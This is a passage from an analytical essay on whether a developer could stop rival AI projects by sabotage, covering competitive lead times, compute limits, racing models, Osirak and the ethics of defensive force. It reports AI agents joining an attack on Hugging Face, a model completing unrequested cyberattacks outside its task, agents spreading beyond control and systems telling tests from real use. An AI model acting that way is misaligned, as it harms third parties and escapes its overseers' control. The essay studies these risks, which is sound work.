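The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that the public campaign for AI rules is regulatory capture. As UA.News summarises his argument, capture takes years and happens mostly in private, while the argument about AI is public and most people distrust the industry. Anthropic's draft is a partial exception, because the company was circulating it privately until Politico obtained a copy. Capture could also come later. Legal Theory Blog's *Bietti & Bellon on Technological Capture* (2026) describes how officials come to rely on technology companies for information and infrastructure, which gives those companies unusual power to shape the law.

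Companies may also allege regulatory capture to defeat rules they dislike, as the online essay *Reverse Regulatory Capture* warns. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) finds that the most common justifications for industry influence include the claim that regulation stifles innovation and appeals to the national interest. Sacks makes both arguments, but that does not show that he is wrong, just as Anthropic's profits do not show that Amodei is wrong.

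One useful check on a proposed rule is whether it burdens its sponsor more than the sponsor's rivals. Amodei's proposed waiting period does fairly well, because it would restrict the fastest developers most. But the check can mislead, because a company that already takes care will find safety rules easy to follow, and a light burden may then be a sign of good practice. A company's support for a rule is more revealing when the rule would force it to change something it does now.

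The critics have proposed checks of their own. Townhall's column noted that audits cost about the same for everyone while liability grows with the harm, and criticized Amodei's September essay for not mentioning product liability. His November essay supports both liability and stricter state laws. His support for state laws conflicts with the October draft, so the next version that Anthropic's lobbyists take to Congress will show whether the company means it.

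Sacks said in September that companies that slowed down without waiting for new rules would earn goodwill, and that otherwise people would know their appeals were an attempt at regulatory capture. Anthropic's later delay to its next big training run counts in its favour, but the company gave up little to pass that test if, as Eli Lifland estimates, the delay hardly postpones dangerous capabilities.

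Cowen would watch spending on computing instead, because it commits real money. In September he saw it rising while the companies talked about a pause. This evidence is not conclusive either, since a developer might buy chips for safety research or sign contracts for computing power years before it needs it. It would be stronger evidence if a developer that had fallen well behind kept asking for limits that would keep it behind.

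## Whether a developer could stop its rivals, and for how long

If a developer cannot stop its rivals, it does not have to decide whether it should. The company that finishes a safe AGI in March has six months to confirm that its own system is safe, find every dangerous project and shut them all down. Someone would then have to prevent those projects from restarting.

### How far ahead the leaders are

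Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of capability and records which model leads. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

A company can stay in first place longer than any one of its models. OpenAI's o1-mini ranked first for 96 days until o1, also from OpenAI, replaced it for another 98, so the company led for more than six months. Its nearest competitor was not necessarily six months behind, because a company that improved its model slightly every few weeks could stay first for years while being only days ahead. Lower rankings also change quickly. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among developers, and two months later Google had taken that place.

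Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed models on average, or six months on a stricter test of what counts as catching up. Because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, these figures also roughly indicate China's lag. CAISI, the American testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI 2026). Its next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), rated that Chinese model as comparable to an American one released six months earlier.

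The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. V4 Pro looked only two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish. CAISI also used private tests, which developers cannot prepare for. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models at one kind of coding in a popular ranking, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the race reset. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

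A developer planning sabotage would care most about its lead in cyber skills. The British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put a newer Chinese model six to seven months behind. These figures all use release dates, so they leave out models that developers keep private. A developer deciding whether to act could not see its rivals' private models either.

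No developer has said how long it would need to check an AGI before ordering it to attack another project. Dario Amodei has proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors, which gives a rough idea of the scale. If the rival project were four to eight months behind, a check of that length would leave one to six months to act. If the rival were another leading developer, it might leave no time, since half of the leading models since GPT-4 lost first place within about seven weeks.

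An AGI could extend its owner's lead over rivals by speeding up the owner's research. But the owner would then be relying on a system that was changing during the months set aside for checking it.

### Whether the developer could trust its own system

About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined in an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, according to METR. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, and states that the company discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI paused some of its work on frontier models (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). A developer that sent agents into a foreign government's data centres would need to find out what they had done there in less than a week.

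OpenAI has since had more direct trouble with a model's obedience. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its assigned scope in internal tests. The decision is to OpenAI's credit, and it suggests that the tests work. But a system sabotaging a laboratory would have to stay within its scope to avoid harming a hospital on the same power supply.

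An outside test supports this. The British institute ran the earlier GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, The Next Web reported. The rate for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. If a campaign against rivals took ten such operations, each with the same independent risk, the older model would have a 52% chance of completing all ten without an unrequested attack, and the newer one about 3%. Real operations may differ from a simulation, and a developer would keep its safeguards on where it could. Still, the more capable model carried out unrequested attacks more often, which weakens the case for expecting the first AGI to be fit for this work.

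Developers' own ratings offer limited reassurance, because no developer has published one for a system under orders to break into other people's computers and stay there. On 1 September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the first of its models to reach that level. That rating measures the damage a model could do and is little evidence of whether it would obey. Anthropic did address obedience in a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, and judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the model's own misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe. That judgement applied to a much weaker model in ordinary use.

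More testing can show that violations are rarer, but each improvement takes many more trials. After 300 trials without a violation, a developer could say with 95% confidence that the true violation rate is below 1%. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a violation. Both estimates hold only if the system behaves the same way in the trials as in a real attack, and a capable system may be able to tell the two apart.

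According to Axios, Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, has described another danger, which is that agents could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond anyone's control. An agent built to hide inside rival projects and survive attempts to remove it would already have many of the skills needed to do this.

### Sabotage, and then watching forever

Yudkowsky's "burn all GPUs" example assumes an AI far more capable than any existing organisation. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd expects progress to be gradual. The first AGI would then not be that capable, and its owner would have to rely on hacking and surveillance to stop rivals.

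The rivals would still have their staff, money and most of their ideas, so they could start again, and new groups could form. The surveillance would therefore have to last as long as an unsafe AGI remained possible. A state that found a foreign AI inside its most important laboratories might also take this as the start of a war, and several of the states concerned have nuclear weapons.

A plan to stop every rival can be likely to fail even if each part of it looks reliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten projects and sabotage has an independent 95% chance of stopping each. It would stop all ten about 60% of the time. If surveillance then had a 3% chance each year of missing a restart, it would last 20 years without a miss about 54% of the time. The whole plan would work about one time in three.

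Herd also doubts that the people in charge would dare to stop their rivals. A company's managers might hesitate, at least until their AGI had explained what would happen if others got one. A government would be more likely to go ahead, but its attack would also be more likely to escalate. Herd concluded in a later edit to the essay that the first groups with an AGI probably would try to stop the rest, even at high risk, before self-improving systems had spread. The argument therefore implies that any attempt would be dangerous or bloody, not that nobody would make one.

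The surveillance might have to reach well beyond data centres. Herd imagines an owner who tells an AGI to hide, build its own factories underground and improve itself there until it can win. This scenario fits poorly with the essay's premise that progress is slow enough to rule out exotic sabotage. Progress that slow should also rule out secret robot factories for some years, during which a watcher could get by with monitoring chips and electricity. The worry becomes serious later, when the people the developer is still watching have better machines.

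The essay considers gentler versions. A few owners of AGIs with similar values might act together. A coalition might run the surveillance through an encrypted system that protected people's privacy, an idea credited to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, though Herd does not know whether it is possible. Herd mainly hopes that the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI will be alarmed enough to declare a worldwide moratorium, win over other governments by sharing the system's benefits, and enforce the ban with as little force as possible. Much of this resembles the treaty that MIRI's researchers want, except that it would begin only after someone had an AGI to enforce it.

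One of the essay's readers argued that an AI blocking dangerous projects would have people's help if the public supported the effort, but would otherwise have to fight them. A system with a good conscience might refuse to do that. An AI that obeys orders would go ahead, but then the outcome would depend entirely on the person giving the orders.

Whether a developer should try also depends on how dangerous the rival's AGI is and how dangerous the attempt would be. If a rival's unsafe AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and sabotage has an even chance of preventing that AGI, acting reduces the total risk only if the attempt itself has less than about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the rival's AGI has a 90% chance of causing one, that threshold rises to about 82%. Much of the disagreement over pivotal acts is about how likely the rival's AGI is to cause a catastrophe.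 Both thresholds assume that the only alternative is to do nothing, and they would be lower if a milder measure could remove some of the risk.

### Destroyed hardware comes back

Destroying chips would avoid some of the problems with sabotaging software, because a company cannot restore a destroyed chip from a backup. But factories would keep making new chips.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the computing power of all installed Nvidia chips was growing about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, chips less than a year old always provide more than half of the total. Factories would replace all of that computing power in about 14 months at their present pace, or in about ten months if they kept expanding as before.

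An attack on the chip factories would gain more time. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, started building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. It had its engineers and suppliers intact, and it could buy equipment from ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Rebuilding after the loss of every advanced chip plant would presumably take longer. The same plants also make many of the chips in phones, cars and medical equipment, so an attack would cut off that supply too.

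Governments would have just learned that whoever has an AGI can disarm everyone else, so they would not treat rebuilding the chip factories as an ordinary business investment, and they could put the new ones under military guard. The developer would have to attack again every few years against better defences, or somebody would have to decide who may make and buy advanced chips.

That somebody could be a group of states, but states willing to do this could have done it before the attack. If the states were unwilling, the developer would have to govern an industry spread over Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States against the wishes of all four.

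Destroying the large data centres would also leave existing models in circulation. According to Epoch AI, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. So within months of the attack, people might be using gaming computers to run models as good as those that previously needed a data centre, provided somebody had already trained the smaller models.

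### How long a limit on computing would hold

Suppose the developer or a group of states gains control of the chips and bans training runs above 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Suppose also that training a dangerous system takes 10^26 operations today, a realistic size for a large run. Epoch AI lists a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4.

Suppose training runs are limited to a hundredth of the operations needed to build a dangerous system. Better algorithms keep reducing the number needed. If that number falls by a factor of r each year, developers could train the system within the limit after log 100 ÷ log r years.

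The second column of the table gives this time for three values of r. The third gives the earliest date by which a small group with 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the most the draft treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring, could finish training. These chips can do about 5 × 10^23 operations a year, so the group would need almost 200 years if it started today. It would finish much sooner if it waited to start until the method needed less compute, and the dates in the table assume that it does.

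| Fall in operations needed, per year | Years until the run fits under the limit | Years until 16 chips could finish it |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The threefold rate comes from "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (2024), in which Ho and colleagues studied language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of five to 14 months. That range alone means the limit could last from 2.8 to 7.8 years. The sixfold rate is a central estimate from "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (2025), which fits one scale of capability to many tests, and is also very uncertain.

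Aaron Scher, who helped write MIRI's draft treaty, suggested the sixtyfold rate in a December 2025 post that he presented as a rough analysis. The rate measures "catch-up" progress, which is how fast the computing needed to reach a capability falls after somebody has first reached it. For example, Epoch AI's figures give Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, a score of 148 on the index, close to the 150 for GPT-5, which was released the previous August. If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of the computing.

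Part of that saving may come from training on the outputs of better models, and some of the rest may not show up on private tests. If nobody had yet built the dangerous system, developers would have no outputs from it to train on, so the sixtyfold rate is probably too fast for that case. The rate fits better if the company with the safe AGI sells access to it, because other groups could then copy its abilities more cheaply. A developer that wanted its limit to last would therefore have to keep its best system to itself.

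There is also evidence that all three rates are too fast. Gundlach and colleagues argued in "On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" (2025) that many of the biggest improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. A world confined to small runs would benefit less from them. It would also have fewer researchers and no large experiments to learn from. If a ban on research halved the pace of progress, the times in the second column would double.

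If efficiency improves threefold a year, another invention as large as the transformer, which cut the computing needed 7.2-fold, would shorten the time the limit remains effective by 1.8 years. The authorities could respond by lowering the limit. Dividing it by ten would add 2.1 years at that rate, but less than seven months if efficiency improves sixtyfold a year. Each reduction would also bring more ordinary computing under supervision.

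So a limit set once and never lowered would probably gain between one and eight years. The MIRI researchers think people may need decades to learn how to build superintelligence safely. If they are right, the limit would have to keep falling for that long.

### Pressure inside the winning project

The time gained is useful only if the winners use it to get the next step right. Thomas Cederborg argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (2024) that they might not. His scenario makes assumptions that favor the winners. An AI with limited powers permanently removes the threat from every competing project. It also keeps a group of artificially enhanced researchers calm and sane in a simulated world, where they have unlimited time to design a "sovereign" AI that will shape the future. They can launch it whenever a majority agrees. A majority can also take the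 vote away from any members whom the enhancement turns out to have damaged.

The researchers improve themselves in stages, trying each new method on only a quarter of the group. The newest generation realises that the latest method has changed its members' values. If the others find out, they will probably take away the newest members' votes. These members can either confess and lose their influence for good, or persuade everyone to launch soon, using a years-old design that nobody has found fault with. They are the cleverest people in the group and probably the most persuasive. They can also argue, truthfully, that waiting is dangerous because the next generation might come out with strange values.

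A design without known faults may still have a terrible one. Cederborg's example is a version of Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. In this version, a kind of parliament settles people's disagreements. He says the parliament gives extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and the most to those who want to do the most harm. He considers the result much worse than extinction, yet the flaw went unnoticed for years in a fairly prominent proposal. He adds that building an AI to a given specification and finding what is wrong with the specification are different skills, and the enhanced researchers might be much better at the first.

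Cederborg admits that each detail makes his story less likely. He included them to show that one complete path to disaster exists, and he thinks there are many others. In one that needs no enhanced humans, the whole population controls the limited AI and can launch a sovereign with a two-thirds majority in a referendum. A group with 70% support is losing one percentage point a year to people with different values. It will lose its two-thirds majority in a little over three years, so it has a strong reason to launch before then, even if the sovereign isn't ready.

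The second story is more convincing because it requires only ordinary politics. A government that had stopped every rival AGI project would still face elections, and its leaders might not trust their successors with the system. A company's founders could similarly fear their board, their investors or a new president. Strict rules about when anyone may launch would help, such as a minimum wait that no majority could shorten. But people who expected to lose power during the wait would have a motive to break the rule, and by then they would control the most powerful AI in the world.

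## Whether readiness to stop rivals makes the race more dangerous

If a company planned to shut other developers down, those developers might react long before it had an AGI that could do it. Andrew Critch expected them to take more risks to finish first, but he gave no examples. Philosophers and economists have built models of such races, and a few states have attacked an enemy's nuclear programme. These models and attacks are relevant to his prediction but don't test it directly.

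### How hostility affects caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first AI. A journal published the paper in 2016, and later researchers have built on it. The rules are simple:

- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*.
- It chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
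- The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so a team can make up for low capability by taking fewer precautions.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works.

The last rule includes the enmity *e*. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

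Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the runner-up can overtake it only by dropping below 0.2. The runner-up's AI would then have at most a 20% chance of working, so winning would be worth at most 0.2. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 to the runner-up, because the leader's AI has a 40% chance of working and would be worth 0.5 to the runner-up if it did. The runner-up therefore gains nothing by cutting its precautions further, and the leader can stay at 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

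The leader's safety level is its advantage divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the advantage is 0.2 and the enmity is 1, the safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same advantage and an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

The table averages over all the advantages a leader might have, using the formula that Armstrong and his co-authors derive, with *µ* set to 1.

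| Enmity | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 23% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer together. The average gap between them is a third of the range of capabilities with two teams and a sixth with five. The race is less dangerous when capability matters more. If *µ* were 4 instead of 1, differences in capability would outweigh skimping on safety, and the risk for two teams with an enmity of 1 would fall from 67% to 23%.

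### Treating a threat as enmity

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity (*e*) measures how bad losing is. A plan to shut down every other project makes losing worse for those projects, so a known plan of that kind can be interpreted as raising *e*, although the paper does not model threats or attacks.

The leader's safety level depends on the runner-up's enmity, not the leader's own. A threat that raised the runner-up's enmity would therefore force the leader to cut its own precautions to stay ahead. In the example above, doubling that enmity from 0.5 to 1 would raise the chance that the leader's own AI causes a disaster from 60% to 80%.

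A threat to shut rivals down raises their enmity less if they doubt it or already expect the worst. If enmity is 0.5 for losing to an ordinary winner and 1 for losing to one that shuts everyone down, and rivals think there is a 40% chance of a shutdown, their enmity rises only from 0.5 to 0.7. The average risk for two teams then rises from 42% to 54%. If rivals already believed that whoever got AGI first would control everything, their enmity would be close to 1 and the threat would hardly change it. Many people working on AGI seem very afraid of losing the race, so Critch's effect may be smaller than in the table.

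A threat might also persuade some teams to give up. Suppose it raised enmity from 0.5 to 1 but made three of five teams drop out. The risk would stay at about 67%, because the two effects would almost exactly cancel. If only two teams dropped out, the risk would rise to 75%.

The model ends when somebody builds the first AI, so it leaves out the main benefit that supporters claim for shutting down rivals, which is stopping a careless one from finishing six months later. It can help estimate how much harm the threat of a shutdown does before the first AGI exists, but it can't show whether stopping later projects would justify that harm.

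People also seem to cut corners under competitive pressure when they play such a race themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice immediately brought faster progress and more money, but added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The size of that risk had no clear effect on their choices. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they fell behind or after their opponent chose it.

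The researchers found the effects of falling behind and of the opponent's choices in exploratory analyses, so these findings need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. In the experiment, the risk also fell only on the player who took it, and no player could shut down an opponent. Still, the results suggest that if a leader's threat alarmed the projects behind it, warning them about the danger might do little to slow them.

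### Why more firms can mean less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of getting AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, they devote a larger part to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

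Each firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI as long as the number of firms stays below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

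Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also makes AGI safer, because the firms can do more safety work, unless the number of firms is above the critical number, in which case it makes AGI more dangerous. So a few well-funded competitors may be safer than a few poor ones, though adding another competitor still shifts resources towards speed.

These results give a careful developer a reason to want fewer rivals. However, a threat doesn't reduce the number of firms in the race until somebody gives up or the developer carries it out. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors consider milder ways to reduce the danger, such as mergers and a cautious public project.

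They also find that if one firm convincingly commits to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too. A company that planned to shut the others down would struggle to make that commitment, because its plan works only if it gets AGI before they do.

### Why rivals need to trust one another to stop

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, ask when two firms that fear a disaster would both stop. In their model, each advance brings more profit but risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. A firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it already has, but the danger ends only when both have stopped.

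Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's future profits by 2% but carry a 3% chance of disaster. The firm does better by stopping if its competitor has stopped, but if the competitor is still going, stopping would put the firm behind without removing the danger. So both firms would like to stop together, but neither wants to stop first.

When the two firms in the model can immediately see each other stop, they always stop before a certain point. A delay in seeing this makes stopping harder, and if the news travels very slowly, the firms may race until disaster is certain. They may also do so if either suspects that the other will never stop, and if their trust is low enough, they race to certain disaster in every equilibrium of the model.

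Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest two ways in which a firm's plan to shut down its competitor could do harm, though they do not model such a plan. A firm that stopped first could no longer count on keeping its existing business, since its rival might finish an AGI and destroy that business. A firm preparing to defeat everyone else would also look much like one that would never stop, so its promise to join a conditional pause would be hard to believe.

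A plan to stop only a firm that refused to pause could make the race less dangerous. If both firms knew that somebody could reliably stop the one that kept going, each could pause without fear of losing the race. This would work better if neither firm held that power.

The two models also differ on whether information helps. Armstrong and colleagues find the race safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With *µ* at 1, two teams and an enmity of 0.5, such teams would take every precaution. If capabilities were public, the chance of disaster would be 42%. Fudenberg and Koh find that learning quickly whether a rival has stopped usually makes it easier to end the race, although it can tempt a firm to wait for the other to stop first.

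These findings are compatible, because a firm can let inspectors confirm that a training run has stopped and still keep secret how good its models are. Someone planning sabotage would want to know both.

### When several projects could act alone

Apart from how rivals react, there is another danger that would remain even if every developer wanted only what was best for humanity. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody. If they each follow their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because one person overestimating its benefits is enough.

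Suppose five projects could each sabotage a safe outsider, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to do so. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one sabotages the outsider is 41%. With ten projects, that chance would be 65%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone in these cases. In the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the unilateralist's curse, Schubert (2022) lists three ways to follow the principle. The group could adopt a procedure for deciding together, discuss the step before anyone takes it, or make it a norm to defer to one another's judgement.

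Requiring everyone to agree can lead to the opposite error. Suppose the outsider really is about to finish an unsafe AGI, and each of the five projects has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmless. There is then a 41% chance that at least one of them will mistakenly veto action.

| Rule for five projects | Chance of a wrong attack on a safe project | Chance of wrongly sparing an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|
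| Any one may act | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority vote guards well against both errors, but only if the five projects make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same false intelligence report, they would all be wrong, and the risk would be 10% under every rule. Developers that asked similar AI systems for advice might also share mistakes. A vote also takes time, and voters who compete with the outsider might share a bias against it.

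The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting without general consent. It notes that Bostrom and his co-authors admit that historical experience does not clearly support their principle. Plenty of good things have presumably happened because somebody ignored a cautious majority. But mistakes made that way were often reversible, and an attack on a nuclear-armed state's laboratory might not be.

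The 41% figure also assumes that five projects can act. In March, only the careful company has an AGI, so the chance of a wrong attack by AGI might be 10%, and it would grow as others caught up. If a norm lets the first successful developer decide for itself, all the later ones could use that norm too.

### What happened after Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed a French-built reactor at Osirak in Iraq before it began operating. Many people have treated the raid as proof that a small attack can stop a dangerous project. In 2002 the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak estimated that it had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to 15 years.

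In 2005, the political scientist Dan Reiter argued in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the raid on Osiraq did not substantially delay an Iraqi bomb. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium, or about five with the most sophisticated design. The CIA estimated that the reactor could produce roughly one kilogram a year, while Iraq estimated two, France four and Israel eight. Even with the best design and no detection, Iraq would therefore have needed between just under eight months and five years to produce enough plutonium for its first bomb.

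Iraq would also have had to hide the work from visiting inspectors and from the French technicians who were always at the reactor. Diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods about 1,200 times. If France had found out, it could have cut off the fuel. Reiter therefore thinks the raid destroyed a poor source of plutonium that outsiders were already watching.

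Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the raid forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route to a bomb. But it also set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed before. Ten years later, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work.

Reiter dates the wish to build a bomb earlier, saying that in December 1979 Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to make a nuclear weapon. If so, the raid strengthened an existing plan instead of starting a new one. In both accounts, Iraq tried harder after the raid and moved the work out of sight. It might have done some of this anyway, because it was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s.

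Reiter also gives some evidence of how a state reacts before it is attacked. Iraq began to consider nuclear weapons in 1971 because it feared that Israel had them. In April 1979, Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant, damaging two reactor cores meant for Iraq, and Saddam's order came eight months later. This fits Critch's prediction, but the timing is weak evidence for it because Reiter says the Iranian revolution that year increased Iraq's interest.

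Braut-Hegghammer's International Security policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, compares such attacks more widely. As of 2011, she counted only three limited attacks on nuclear sites: on a Norwegian heavy-water plant in 1942–43, on Osirak, and on a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. She suggests that the effect depends on how advanced the programme is. A state that has just begun may decide that rebuilding costs too much. One that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and has more reason to want a weapon. Results are mixed for states in between, though fear of another attack may deter some of them.

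A leading AI project would be closer to the advanced state than to the beginner, because it would have experienced staff, copies of its work and investors who wanted a return. It might also respond to an attack by hiding. If someone attacked a data centre that outside inspectors already visited, its owner would have a good reason to build the next one where nobody could inspect it.

An AI company differs from Iraq in other ways. The managers of a careless project mostly want a product to sell, so an attack would not give them Saddam's reason for wanting a weapon. It might give their government that reason, especially if the government thought the attacker was about to dominate it. Iraq also had few ways to retaliate in 1981, whereas some governments that might protect an AI project have nuclear weapons.

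Iraq was close to a bomb ten years after the raid, which makes the attack look like a failure. But a ten-year delay would be a success for an AGI developer that needed one more year of safety research. An AI project might recover faster than Iraq did, though, because it could restart on rented chips, while Iraq had to build scarce and unusual equipment.

### When a threat might make a rival more careful

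A threat to shut down unsafe projects could also work as intended, by making carelessness less rewarding than caution. The danger of a catastrophe may not do this on its own. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe harms every competitor, whoever causes it, so it does not affect whether one of them should move before the others. A shutdown harms one project in particular, so the threat of one could change what that project does.

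Suppose a project has a 60% chance of beating its competitors if it skimps on safety and a 40% chance if it is careful. Suppose also that a company with a powerful AI would shut down half of the winners that had skimped and none that had been careful. Skimping would then give the project only a 30% chance of winning and surviving, so its managers would do better by being careful.

If the company would shut down half of all winners, careful or not, the careful project's chance would fall to 20% and skimping would again be the better strategy. Even if the company were more selective and wrongly shut down only 30% of careful projects, their chance would be 28%, still below the careless project's 30%. With these numbers, the threat encourages caution only if the company spares more than three-quarters of the careful projects.

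A threat to stop only careless rivals could make the race safer, but a threat to stop everyone, such as "burn all GPUs", would probably make it more dangerous. For the narrower threat to work, a rival would need to know what counted as careless, expect to be caught, and believe that the company making the threat would leave it alone if it complied. The last condition is hard for a competitor to meet, because a company that could shut down a careless rival could usually shut down a careful one too, and would profit from it.

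*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one power races to AGI, its opponents become more likely to race too. But it also lists carefully designed deterrence as a possible alternative to racing. Deterrence between states has problems, especially in judging how far a rival has progressed. A company would face the same problems and would lack a state's treaties, embassies and experience of standoffs.

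A threat can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it, and a secret threat could still leak and cause widespread alarm. The company would therefore have to announce its conditions early, while it was still practical for the careless rival to change its methods. If the company waited until March, the rival's managers would have six months left. They could use that time to redo their safety work, but if they expected to be attacked regardless, they would do better to hide their computers and try to finish before September.

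## Whether anyone has the right to stop them by force

A threat to stop careless projects deters nobody unless the company would carry it out. Carrying it out would mean breaking into another organisation's computers and wrecking its work, perhaps injuring people, even though the managers there mean no harm and may have broken no law. Philosophers have written a great deal about when someone may harm one person to protect others. Most of their examples involve murderers, runaway cars or wars, but some concern people who endanger others without meaning to.

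### Four conditions for defensive harm

Someone who harms a person to protect others usually has to show four things:

- There is a real threat of serious and unjust harm.
- The person who suffers the defensive harm is liable to it, meaning that they have no right against it in these circumstances.
- The harm is necessary, because nothing milder would work.
- The harm is proportionate to the danger.

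Force can sometimes be justified against someone who isn't liable to it, meaning someone who hasn't lost the right not to be harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes liability from a "lesser-evil" justification, as when someone diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and kills one worker on a side track. Unlike a murderer killed while attacking his victim, who has no complaint, the worker keeps the right not to be killed. The good therefore has to be much greater than the harm, and many people think compensation can be claimed on the worker's behalf. Some philosophers think the worker may also fight back.

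An attack on the careless rival would probably need both justifications, because the managers might be liable but a patient in a hospital that shares the rival's power supply would not be.

### Whether the rival's people are liable

Jeff McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, argues that people can be liable to being killed in self-defense without being to blame. In his example, a careful driver loses control of a well-maintained car through bad luck, and a pedestrian can survive only by blowing up the car. The driver chose to drive, knowing that this posed a tiny risk to others. McMahan thinks it is fairer for the driver to suffer the harm than the pedestrian, who imposed no such risk.

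On this view, the rival's managers are liable to defensive force despite their company's good intentions, because they chose a dangerous activity, could foresee the danger and skimped on precautions. McMahan treats liability as a matter of degree, so defenders may use more force against these managers than against someone who took every precaution.

He contrasts the driver with a man whose phone a villain has secretly wired to a bomb. The man will set off the bomb by making a call, but he is not liable, because nobody expects a phone call to kill. An accountant at the rival company is much more like the phone's owner than the driver, while an engineer who knew about the skipped safety tests is more like the driver.

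The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several competing accounts of liability, which can be applied to the managers of an unsafe project as follows.

| What makes someone liable for a threat | Managers who skimped on safety | Managers who took care but were unlucky |
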